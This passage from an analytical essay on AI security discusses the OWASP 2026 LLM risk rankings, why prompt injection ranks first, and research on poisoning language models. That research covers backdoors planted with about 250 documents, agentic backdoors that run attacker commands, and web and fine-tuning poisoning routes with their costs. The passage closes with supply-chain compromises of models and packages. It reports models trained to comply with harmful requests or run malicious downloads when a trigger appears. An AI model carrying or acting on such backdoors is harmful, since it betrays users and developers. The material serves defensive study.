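Rating by use refutes the claim that every successful model compromise is worse than every other successful attack, since Microsoft would rate some backdoors Low. But someone who considers model compromise the most serious class of attack could still argue that it is worse than other attacks on the same system, or that its worst case is worse than that of any other class.

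It also assumes that the assessor knows how people will use the model. A hospital knows how it uses the models it runs, but an organisation that releases weights for anyone to download usually doesn't know how others use them. Suppose 1,000 organisations install a model, 990 to draft routine text and ten to help decide on loans or medical treatment. Most of them could reasonably call a backdoor a minor problem. But the publisher has to choose one rating for all 1,000, and if it rates by the worst use, a backdoor in almost any popular model will be Critical.

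A company protecting its own product therefore has good reason to rate a model compromise by how the model is used. By the same reasoning, the publisher or host of a widely used model has reason to consider compromise nearly always grave, because some users will be using the model for something important.

### The 2026 Top 10

The best-known ranking that puts other risks first is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which lists the most critical security risks to applications that use large language models. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition on August 3, 2026, and the previous edition is called the 2025 list.

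| Risk | Place in 2026 | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 8 | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 |

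Supply chain and poisoning each fell one place because excessive agency moved above them. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, reports that training data poisoning was third and supply chain fifth in the 2023 list. Poisoning has therefore dropped one place in each new edition, although the entry now covers more than it did in 2023.

Earlier editions of OWASP's ranking relied on practitioners' votes alone. For 2026, OWASP also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 had enough detail. The security companies Invicti, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and ReversingLabs report that the vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that they didn't want one noisy year of data to override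 practitioners' judgement.

This makes fifth place hard to interpret. Suppose OWASP averaged the two sets of ranks with these weights. A risk ranked second by voters and fourteenth in the incident records would score 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 14 = 5, and so would a risk ranked sixth by voters and second in the records. OWASP may combine the figures in another way, but the problem would remain. Invicti, ReversingLabs and Respan describe a wide gap between votes and records for prompt injection and for misinformation. None of them gives separate ranks for poisoning, so its overall place doesn't show whether practitioners fear it more or less than the records would justify.

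Of the four risks ranked above poisoning, only prompt injection is a clearly separate attack. Sensitive information disclosure is an outcome that either a backdoor or a prompt injection could cause. Excessive agency means that an application gives a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. Respan describes it as a weakness that lets a model do damage whatever made it misbehave, and the cause could be a backdoor. The supply-chain entry overlaps with poisoning because it covers training data, base models and adapters.

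The boundaries between entries also affect where model compromise ranks. Someone who downloads a backdoored base model could report it under supply chain or under poisoning, which OWASP ranks separately. A single entry for both might have placed higher, though we can't tell how much higher from the two ranks. But the poisoning entry also includes corrupted documents in retrieval systems, which leave the model unchanged, so its rank partly reflects concern about inference-time attacks.

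### Why practitioners put prompt injection first

Their main reason is that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so every defence lowers the probability of an attack "without reaching zero". Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, said practitioners once expected to avoid prompt injection by being careful enough, as they could with SQL injection, but have given up that hope.

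The attack can also reach a model through anything the model reads. Invicti points to instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and to each new connection between a model and outside software. These claims are about likelihood, and high likelihood can justify ranking injection first even if a typical injection does less damage than a typical backdoor.

Two other reasons concern severity. Agents have increased the harm an injection can do, because they can be manipulated into taking harmful actions, whereas a manipulated chatbot may embarrass its owner. An injection can also persist if an agent writes the hostile text into its long-term memory or a document store, where it will affect every later session that reads it. This weakens the case for ranking model compromise first, which treats persistence as one of the properties that distinguish a backdoor from other attacks.

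Some difference remains, because memory and documents belong to a particular application, and its owner can delete the corrupted entries without retraining the model. A backdoor in a base model can reach applications that share no memory or documents. But if an injection stays in an agent's memory for six months and leaks customer records throughout, the organisation running the agent may care little that the attack didn't spread to other companies.

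OWASP recommends designing the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when an attacker fools the model. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth gave ReversingLabs the example of an agent that can reach only one record instead of a whole database. The same precaution would limit the damage from a trained-in backdoor, because the agent could reach only that record.

Not all practitioners accept this emphasis on limiting agents. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize argued that agents need freedom to find and repair their own security gaps, so restricting them could make systems less secure. OWASP's announcement (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, who takes the opposite view and says that excessive agency is where expert judgement and the incident record "agree most clearly". They disagree about how much a compromised model should be able to do, which matters as much for backdoors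 as for injection.

### Low counts and hidden compromises

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP argues that fewer clean exploits reach a public database because teams defend hard against injection.

This is plausible, but the count would also be low if prompt injection seldom did serious damage. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many attacks people attempted and how often they succeeded against systems with weak defences. Databases of known flaws and harms are a poor source for either figure. Neither the low count nor the defence explanation therefore shows whether practitioners are right about prompt injection.

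A trained-in backdoor could be missing from the records for a different reason. A case gets into a public database only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to the model and publishes the findings. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 backdoors take effect in a year, victims notice a fifth of them, investigators trace a tenth of those to the model, and half of the traced cases become public. The databases would contain ten cases. If victims noticed half of 1,000 malicious software packages, and investigators traced nine-tenths of those and published half, the databases would contain 225. Two equally common attacks could therefore differ more than twentyfold in the records.

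A backdoor could also be recorded under another category. If it makes a model give a confident wrong answer, the victim may report an ordinary error, which would count as misinformation. Misinformation ranks near the top in the incident records, although voters ranked it near the bottom. Most of the misinformation incidents may well be ordinary errors, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that backdoors caused any of them. But OWASP's classifiers worked from written reports, so they were unlikely to identify a backdoor that the victim had missed.

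The votes have the same problem. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that votes reflect what practitioners worry about, while incidents reflect what has caused harm. Practitioners who have never knowingly encountered a backdoor have to judge the threat from published research, whereas many of them deal with prompt injection at work. They might rank backdoors too low because they rarely see them, or too high because papers tend to describe attacks that worked. For misinformation, the votes were far from the incident record.

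Hidden backdoors have probably not already done enormous damage, though, because victims tend to notice a large loss even if they misunderstand its cause. The backdoors most likely to be missing from the records are those that do small amounts of harm and those that have not yet acted. Incident counts can't measure the severity of a dormant backdoor, because its harm lies in the future. They are probably a better guide to malicious code in model files and packages, which ordinary security tools have some chance of finding.

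## How much poisoned data an attacker needs

We can't tell from incident records how often attackers plant backdoors, but researchers can measure how much poisoned data it takes to plant one. They poison a dataset themselves, train a model on it and test whether the trigger works. For BadNets, a 10% share of triggered images was enough. The same share of the data for a language model trained on 11 trillion tokens would be more than a trillion tokens. If the amount of poisoned data has to grow with the training data, the largest models are the hardest to attack.

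### Why a model can learn something it rarely sees

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.7, while one given a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a loss of 11.5. When a strange phrase is followed by text that the model gave a low probability, the loss is high and the training program changes the weights more than it would for an ordinary sentence, so a few such examples can have a disproportionately large influence.

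The model can reduce its loss on the poisoned text by changing how it responds to the trigger while its other predictions stay almost the same, so its accuracy on clean inputs barely changes. Clean examples do little to reverse this if the trigger never appears in them. A very common word wouldn't work as the trigger, because millions of clean sentences would train the model to respond to it normally.

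There was still good reason to expect larger datasets to dilute the poison. A model stores everything it learns in the same weights, so each clean example shifts them slightly, and enough clean examples could gradually erase an association that nothing reinforces. Researchers therefore tended to specify poison as a percentage of the training data. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same percentage meant more poisoned examples, which made attacking them look impractical. But larger models also need fewer examples to learn something, which helps the attacker, and only an experiment could show which effect was stronger.

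### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest such experiment at the time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight, which earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

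Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and a run of randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Gibberish is harmless in itself, but researchers can measure it during pre-training. They can't tell whether a backdoor switches off a model's refusals until the model has learned to refuse.

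Souly and colleagues measured success by having the model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded by that point.

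With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every size of model. Charts published by Anthropic show an increase of about 240 for the smallest model and mostly between 400 and 500 for the others, so the largest models were no more resistant than the smallest. With 500 documents, the four sizes followed almost the same course throughout training. The attack failed on all four with 100 documents, which is consistent with the two largest models beginning to respond to the trigger only after seeing roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

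The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach 0.1% of the training data, a share that an earlier study of pre-training used.

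| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues tested the same idea on a second behaviour. They resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original pre-training, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin-sounding words. They varied how many poisoned examples they put in each poisoned batch (a batch is the group of examples processed before each change to the weights) and how often such batches appeared. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting more in each batch made the attack less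 efficient. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive weight changes on poisoned data, so 100 examples spread over many batches would teach it more than 100 in one batch.

The effect of some kinds of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies general damage to a model and finds that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. An attacker who wants to make a whole model worse must therefore supply more poison as the dataset grows. A backdoor with a rare trigger doesn't require this, because so little of the clean data affects how the model responds to the trigger.

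### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

The largest model in the study was small by current standards. Many developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, and the study tested heavier training only by doubling the data for the two smallest models. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the result makes data theft attacks more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of leaking data.

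Souly and colleagues also did not put their 72 models through realistic safety training. In smaller tests, they fine-tuned the German-switching models on examples of the correct behaviour, which brought attack success close to zero in Pythia and reduced it sharply in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. But those examples taught the models specifically to answer German questions in English, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't target it so precisely.

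Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour, in which the backdoor made an AI agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it. An attacker could change that program at any time without touching the model again. The researchers poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

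Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from someone at that company. Each model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. After all later training, they gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

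| Weights | Success with the file path | Success with the rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The figures look high because they allow 32 attempts. If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8% per attempt would produce 92.7% over 32 attempts. But an attacker may need only one success, and an agent in daily use will encounter a common trigger many times. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

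These results suggest that a backdoor planted in pre-training can survive ordinary later training, which partly answers the question about harmful behaviour. They don't show that 250 documents are enough, because a share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 for the largest model, using the rare characters, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, again with 32 attempts at each. With 50,000 documents the figure was 0.8%, and they attribute the lower rate with more documents to having trained only one model at each level. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish study, but had far less effect. Hu and colleagues didn't try the file path with fewer documents, so the minimum for their most successful attack is unknown.

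The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. When they were sample conversations in which an assistant gave the malicious command, the attack using the file path succeeded only 3.2% of the time in the largest model. The 92.7% success rate came from documents that stated the association as a fact in ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a pattern of replies more easily than learned information about what a situation calls for. Prose is also harder for a developer to filter out because it doesn't look like a planted conversation.

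Attack success rose with model size at every stage of this experiment, but the largest model had only 4 billion weights. Hu and colleagues are extrapolating when they expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. The dataset also didn't grow with the models, as it would in practice, so the experiment doesn't test whether more clean data would dilute the poison.

### How poison could get into data from the web

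An attacker who has written 250 documents still has to get them into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do this without guessing which pages a developer would collect.

In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains that appear in a dataset made up of web addresses rather than the content itself. If it is an image dataset, the attacker can then serve different pictures but can't change the captions, which the publisher lists with the addresses. Using prices from July 2023, Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large sets of captioned images, for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

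People were still downloading these datasets years after their release. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded who requested pictures, without serving any. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test whether an attacker could succeed by replacing pictures but not captions, they also trained an image model on LAION-400M with 1,000 pictures swapped, or 0.00025% of the set. The attack used no trigger, and in 60% of cases it made the model misclassify the particular image they had targeted.

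The other method, frontrunning, is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot that developers use as training data. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But the programs that made the English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when they would reach a given article. Even if volunteers undid the edit soon afterwards, it would stay in the snapshot.

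Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning on two datasets and found none. They reported the problem to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the checks they recommended. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic checksum for each file, and the download program rejects files that don't match. The researchers also wrote the changes needed to add these checks to the most popular download program. For Wikipedia, they recommended taking snapshots in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators had reviewed them.

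The protection is far from complete. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes. LAION published hashes for one version of its later dataset, but they cover only the addresses and captions, not the images. Strict checks can also discard harmless images. About 175 million of LAION-400M's images had changed by April 2022, so a developer who rejected every altered file would have lost more than 40% of the dataset, although none of the domains that Carlini and colleagues sampled looked malicious.

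Hashes also can't help if the poison is on the page when the publisher first collects it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a way of doing that on a large scale, by posting comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a comment would reach a training set by following it through each stage of the process:

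- 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments survived when software extracted the plain text from the page.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting software could manage. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would need to post about 6,300 comments, if every site accepted them.

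The estimate is less alarming than the 250-document result makes it seem. The comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they tested. They simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites, and they used the filters of one open dataset, Dolma 3, which may be stricter or looser than those of private developers.

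Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments could change a model's preferences without a trigger, for example by making it favour one car maker over another. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights chose the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the difference to 2.6 points. In a model with 65 million weights, it reduced the difference from 18.6 points to 7.4. The larger model therefore lost more of the bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the poison's effect.

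The difference may come from the kind of behaviour, since clean fine-tuning probably affects general preferences more than it affects the response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. The form of the text could matter too, because Graf and colleagues wrote their poison as questions and answers, and the sample conversations in the other experiment also lost most of their effect. Either way, model size alone doesn't determine whether poison lasts.

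### Fine-tuning and preference data

An attacker could also be one of the contractors who supply examples for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

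They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They fitted an equation to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^β)

According to this equation, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to get the same success rate on a dataset a hundred times larger. The equation is rough, since it predicts 80% success with fewer than 40 examples, and Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit as well. The training settings mattered more. When the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each batch changes the weights, to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

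*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) covers 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more quickly, although Google's Gemma 2 series seemed to show the opposite trend. The largest of these models are bigger than any in the pre-training experiments, but fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on language.

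A hostile reviewer can also poison preference data by marking the harmful answer as the better one whenever a prompt contains the trigger. Developers use such judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the main model to earn high scores. The poison therefore has to affect the reward model strongly enough to change the main model too. Souly and colleagues cite several studies in which such attacks worked, but these studies didn't examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. It remains unclear whether a fixed number of false judgements would be enough for a dataset of any size.

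According to Digital Trends, in July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear used just ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model reliably write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Paxton-Fear is a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for the security company Semgrep. She had first fine-tuned the model to use different JavaScript conventions from the ones a user asked for. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise.

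AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar experiment on five open-weight models. A small adapter gave each model a backdoor that acted only when someone asked for changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. All of the kernel changes the models wrote contained malicious code, but they behaved normally on the other tasks in the test.

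Paxton-Fear's ten examples and the 250 documents involve attackers with different amounts of control over training, so comparing them doesn't show that the attack has become 25 times easier. Someone who controls the fine-tuning decides how much clean data to include, how often to repeat the poisoned examples and how high to set the learning rate. They can test the model, adjust it and try again, and no developer will retrain it before its release. Someone who posts text on the web has none of these advantages, has to guess what the filters will accept, and may wait months to find out whether the attack worked.

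| Attacker | Poison needed in experiments | What the attacker can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the fine-tuning | 10 examples for insecure code | Whether anyone uses the model |
| Contributes some fine-tuning data | 50 to 90 examples to switch language | Training settings, checks on the data, later training |
| Places documents on the web | 250 for gibberish; about 500,000 for 92.7% success with a malicious command | Collection, filtering, training settings, all later training |

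Paxton-Fear's result is good evidence that a hostile supplier can produce a backdoored model cheaply, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an outsider could poison a model that a leading company trains and runs itself.

### What would settle the question for frontier models

An outsider would have to attack roughly n ÷ p pages, where n is the number of poisoned documents the model must be trained on and p is the chance that an attempt on one page puts a document into the training set. If p is the 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimated, 250 documents require about 190,000 attempts. The 500,000 documents in the strongest attack by Hu and colleagues would require nearly 400 million.

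Even that figure assumes that the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same for a larger dataset. If the attacker instead had to poison 0.1% of 11 trillion tokens, they would need about 55 million documents of the same length and around 40 billion attempts. So far, only experiments with simple behaviours or with fine-tuning support a constant number.

The most useful experiment would be to plant a harmful backdoor in models of increasing size, keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the dataset grows with the model, and then give every model the safety training a commercial developer would use. Repeating this with different numbers of poisoned documents would show how n changes. The largest models would need well over 13 billion weights, and only a large developer or a government could easily pay for that.

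Developers are also the only ones who could measure p for their own models, by placing harmless, recognisable documents on real websites, with the owners' permission, and counting how many reached the final training set. Anthropic argues that getting data into the training set was always a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. If that is right, we would learn more from a leading developer's published estimate of p than from another experiment on n. If the attack needs a few hundred documents and p is near 0.13%, one person with posting software could carry it out, but if p were a thousand times lower, even the gibberish backdoor would take about 190 million attempts.

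## How compromised models and packages reach their users

An outsider who posts poisoned text has to hope that a developer collects it. Uploading a finished model or a software package is more direct, because the victims install it themselves.

Take an imaginary insurance company that wants software to sort its customers' emails. An engineer visits Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models and datasets, and finds a language model that someone has already fine-tuned for similar work. By the time the product is running, the company has trusted:

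- the account that published the model
- the organisation that trained the base weights underneath it
- whoever made the adapter that teaches it insurance terms
- the format of the model files, which may let them run code
- the software packages that load and run the model
- the build system, which collects these parts and assembles the product

Attackers or researchers have got through at every one of these points. Nearly all the real attacks, as opposed to demonstrations, delivered malicious code.

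### Accounts and names

Software usually requests a model from Hugging Face by the author's name and the model's name. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after an author deletes their account, anyone else can register the author's name and upload a different model under the old model's name. Software that still requests the old model by those names then downloads the new one.

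If the author deletes the account, users will probably notice because their software stops working. They are less likely to notice if the author first transfers the model to another account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one and their software keeps working. If the author later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect ends and the same request fetches the stranger's model.

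Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that both offered Hugging Face models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote control of the machine running it. On Vertex AI, they reached a container with limited access to anything else. On Azure AI Foundry, they got the permissions of the machine serving the model, which they describe as a first foothold in the customer's cloud environment. They removed the code afterwards. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models with missing authors and blocks their deployment.

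The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models under names anyone could claim. These projects were exposed to takeovers, though the only takeovers Unit 42 describes are its own. This exposure also means that our engineer could avoid Hugging Face, choose a model from a cloud company's catalogue, and still receive whatever a stranger had uploaded to Hugging Face.

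Attackers can also imitate a well-known publisher. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, found the repository on May 7, 2026, and Hugging Face took it down.

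By then the page had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names fit one of two auto-generated patterns. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims, and popularity is a poor reason to trust a model. Two weeks earlier, another account had uploaded six other repositories with nearly the same script.

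### Weights and adapters

Even if the account is genuine, the engineer depends on the people who trained the weights. The best-known demonstration of altered weights is PoisonGPT (2023), by Mithril Security. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* recounts that Mithril edited the open model GPT-J to answer particular prompts with false historical claims, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model passed benchmarks and behaved normally in most other contexts. It has no known victims. PoisonGPT showed that someone could publish such a model, but not how many people would have chosen it over the original.

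An adapter adds another supplier. In the common type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the adapter changes a table of weights W by adding the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter contains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The adapter file is small and easy to share, and a developer can swap adapters while the system is running. But a developer who verifies that W comes from the genuine base model still hasn't checked BA. The Linux kernel backdoor in AISLE's experiment was in an adapter of this general kind, on top of unaltered base models.

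Users also have to trust the people inside the organisation that trains the model. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. It said that the sabotage had not affected its commercial products and that press reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. The case shows that insiders do attack training runs, but the known aim was disruption, and ByteDance did not report a hidden trigger.

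### Files that run code when loaded

Many developers save models in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, which can include function calls. Anyone who makes the file can therefore run a program on the computer of whoever loads it. Models in the Keras format can also contain code, in a component called a Lambda layer.

The software company JFrog scans new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day. Early in 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with harmful code. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about half of these could hijack objects on the user's device, and about a fifth opened a connection that could let an outsider control the device. PyTorch models, which generally use pickle, made up 95% of the total.

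JFrog says that most of the payloads in these "harmful" models were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that they could run code, for example by opening the calculator. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) reports that JFrog considered ten of the models "truly malicious".

Even the most worrying file, a model called goober2, is hard to classify as an attack or as research. It gave remote control of the user's computer to an address on a South Korean research network, so a researcher may have made it. A second account then published nearly the same code with a warning not to download it. Users reported a dangerous payload in another model from that account, which JFrog takes as a sign that the model had victims. JFrog also let the attacker's server connect to a decoy computer full of fake secrets, but nobody sent a command during the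 day the connection lasted.

Hugging Face scans for such files, but at the time of JFrog's report it labelled suspicious ones as unsafe and still allowed downloads. In January 2025, ReversingLabs found two models with remote-control code that the scanner had not labelled. The scanner probably missed them because they used an unusual type of compression. Their pickle data was also broken partway through, and the scanner looked for dangerous functions only if a file was valid. But a program loading the file runs each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious code runs before the program reaches the broken part. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of ReversingLabs' report and changed its scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like tests of a new method and didn't report any victims.

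Hugging Face's own solution is a format called Safetensors, which stores a model's numbers without executable code. Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* says that HiddenLayer's researchers discovered a vulnerability in the service that converts older files to this format. The researchers said only that it was "possible" to hijack models passing through the service, so SC Media appears to be mistaken in reporting that attackers exploited it.

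If our insurance company accepts only Safetensors files, it blocks the pickle attack. A trained-in backdoor would survive conversion to Safetensors, because it is in the model's weights. The company would also have to avoid running other files from the same page. The fake OpenAI model delivered its malware through a separate script, so a safe format for the weights would not have helped.

### Packages and build systems

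The engineer now has a model but needs software to run it. Most of that software comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository where anyone can upload packages. A package can require others, which the installer fetches automatically.

In December 2022 an attacker used this process to attack users of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and running models. PyTorch's experimental "nightly" version required a package called torchtriton, which was meant to come from PyTorch's own server. The attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI. Because the standard installer gave PyPI priority, people who used it to install the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and 30 got the attacker's package.

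According to PyTorch, the false package contained a program that collected passwords and keys from the computer's settings, the contents of the folder where users keep their login keys, and up to 1,000 files from their home directory. The program sent this data out disguised as requests for internet addresses. It ran only if the user's code loaded the package explicitly, which PyTorch did not do by default, and the stable version of PyTorch was safe. PyTorch did not say how many victims there were. Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) adds that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, but the victims had no other evidence of the deletion.

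The Ultralytics attack two years later began in the project's build system. Ultralytics makes a popular package for recognising objects in images. On December 4, 2024, someone proposed changes to the project from a branch (a separate working copy of the code) whose name contained a hidden command, and the project's automatic build process ran the command. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker then corrupted a store of temporary files that the build process reused. The finished packages contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers, although the public source code remained clean.

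Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first compromised version was on PyPI for about 12 hours and the second for one hour. The developers published clean versions, but they had not revoked an old access token. On December 7 the attacker used it to upload two more compromised versions directly.

*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) provides some rare evidence about victims. One of the later versions sent information from each computer to a free logging service that kept only the first 100 messages at each of two addresses. Each infected run sent two messages, and both logs filled up within about a minute and a half, so the version must have run roughly 100 times by then, from no more than 34 internet addresses. Nearly half of the messages came from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and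 tests software automatically, so many of the victims were temporary machines that no person was using directly. The logs can't show how many more victims there were after they filled up.

Some Google Colab users learned of the attack when Google banned them for suspected abuse because their accounts were mining cryptocurrency. Hugging Face's scanner had also flagged several Ultralytics models, which led to reports that the models were malicious. Schulz and colleagues examined the models and concluded that the flags were false alarms.

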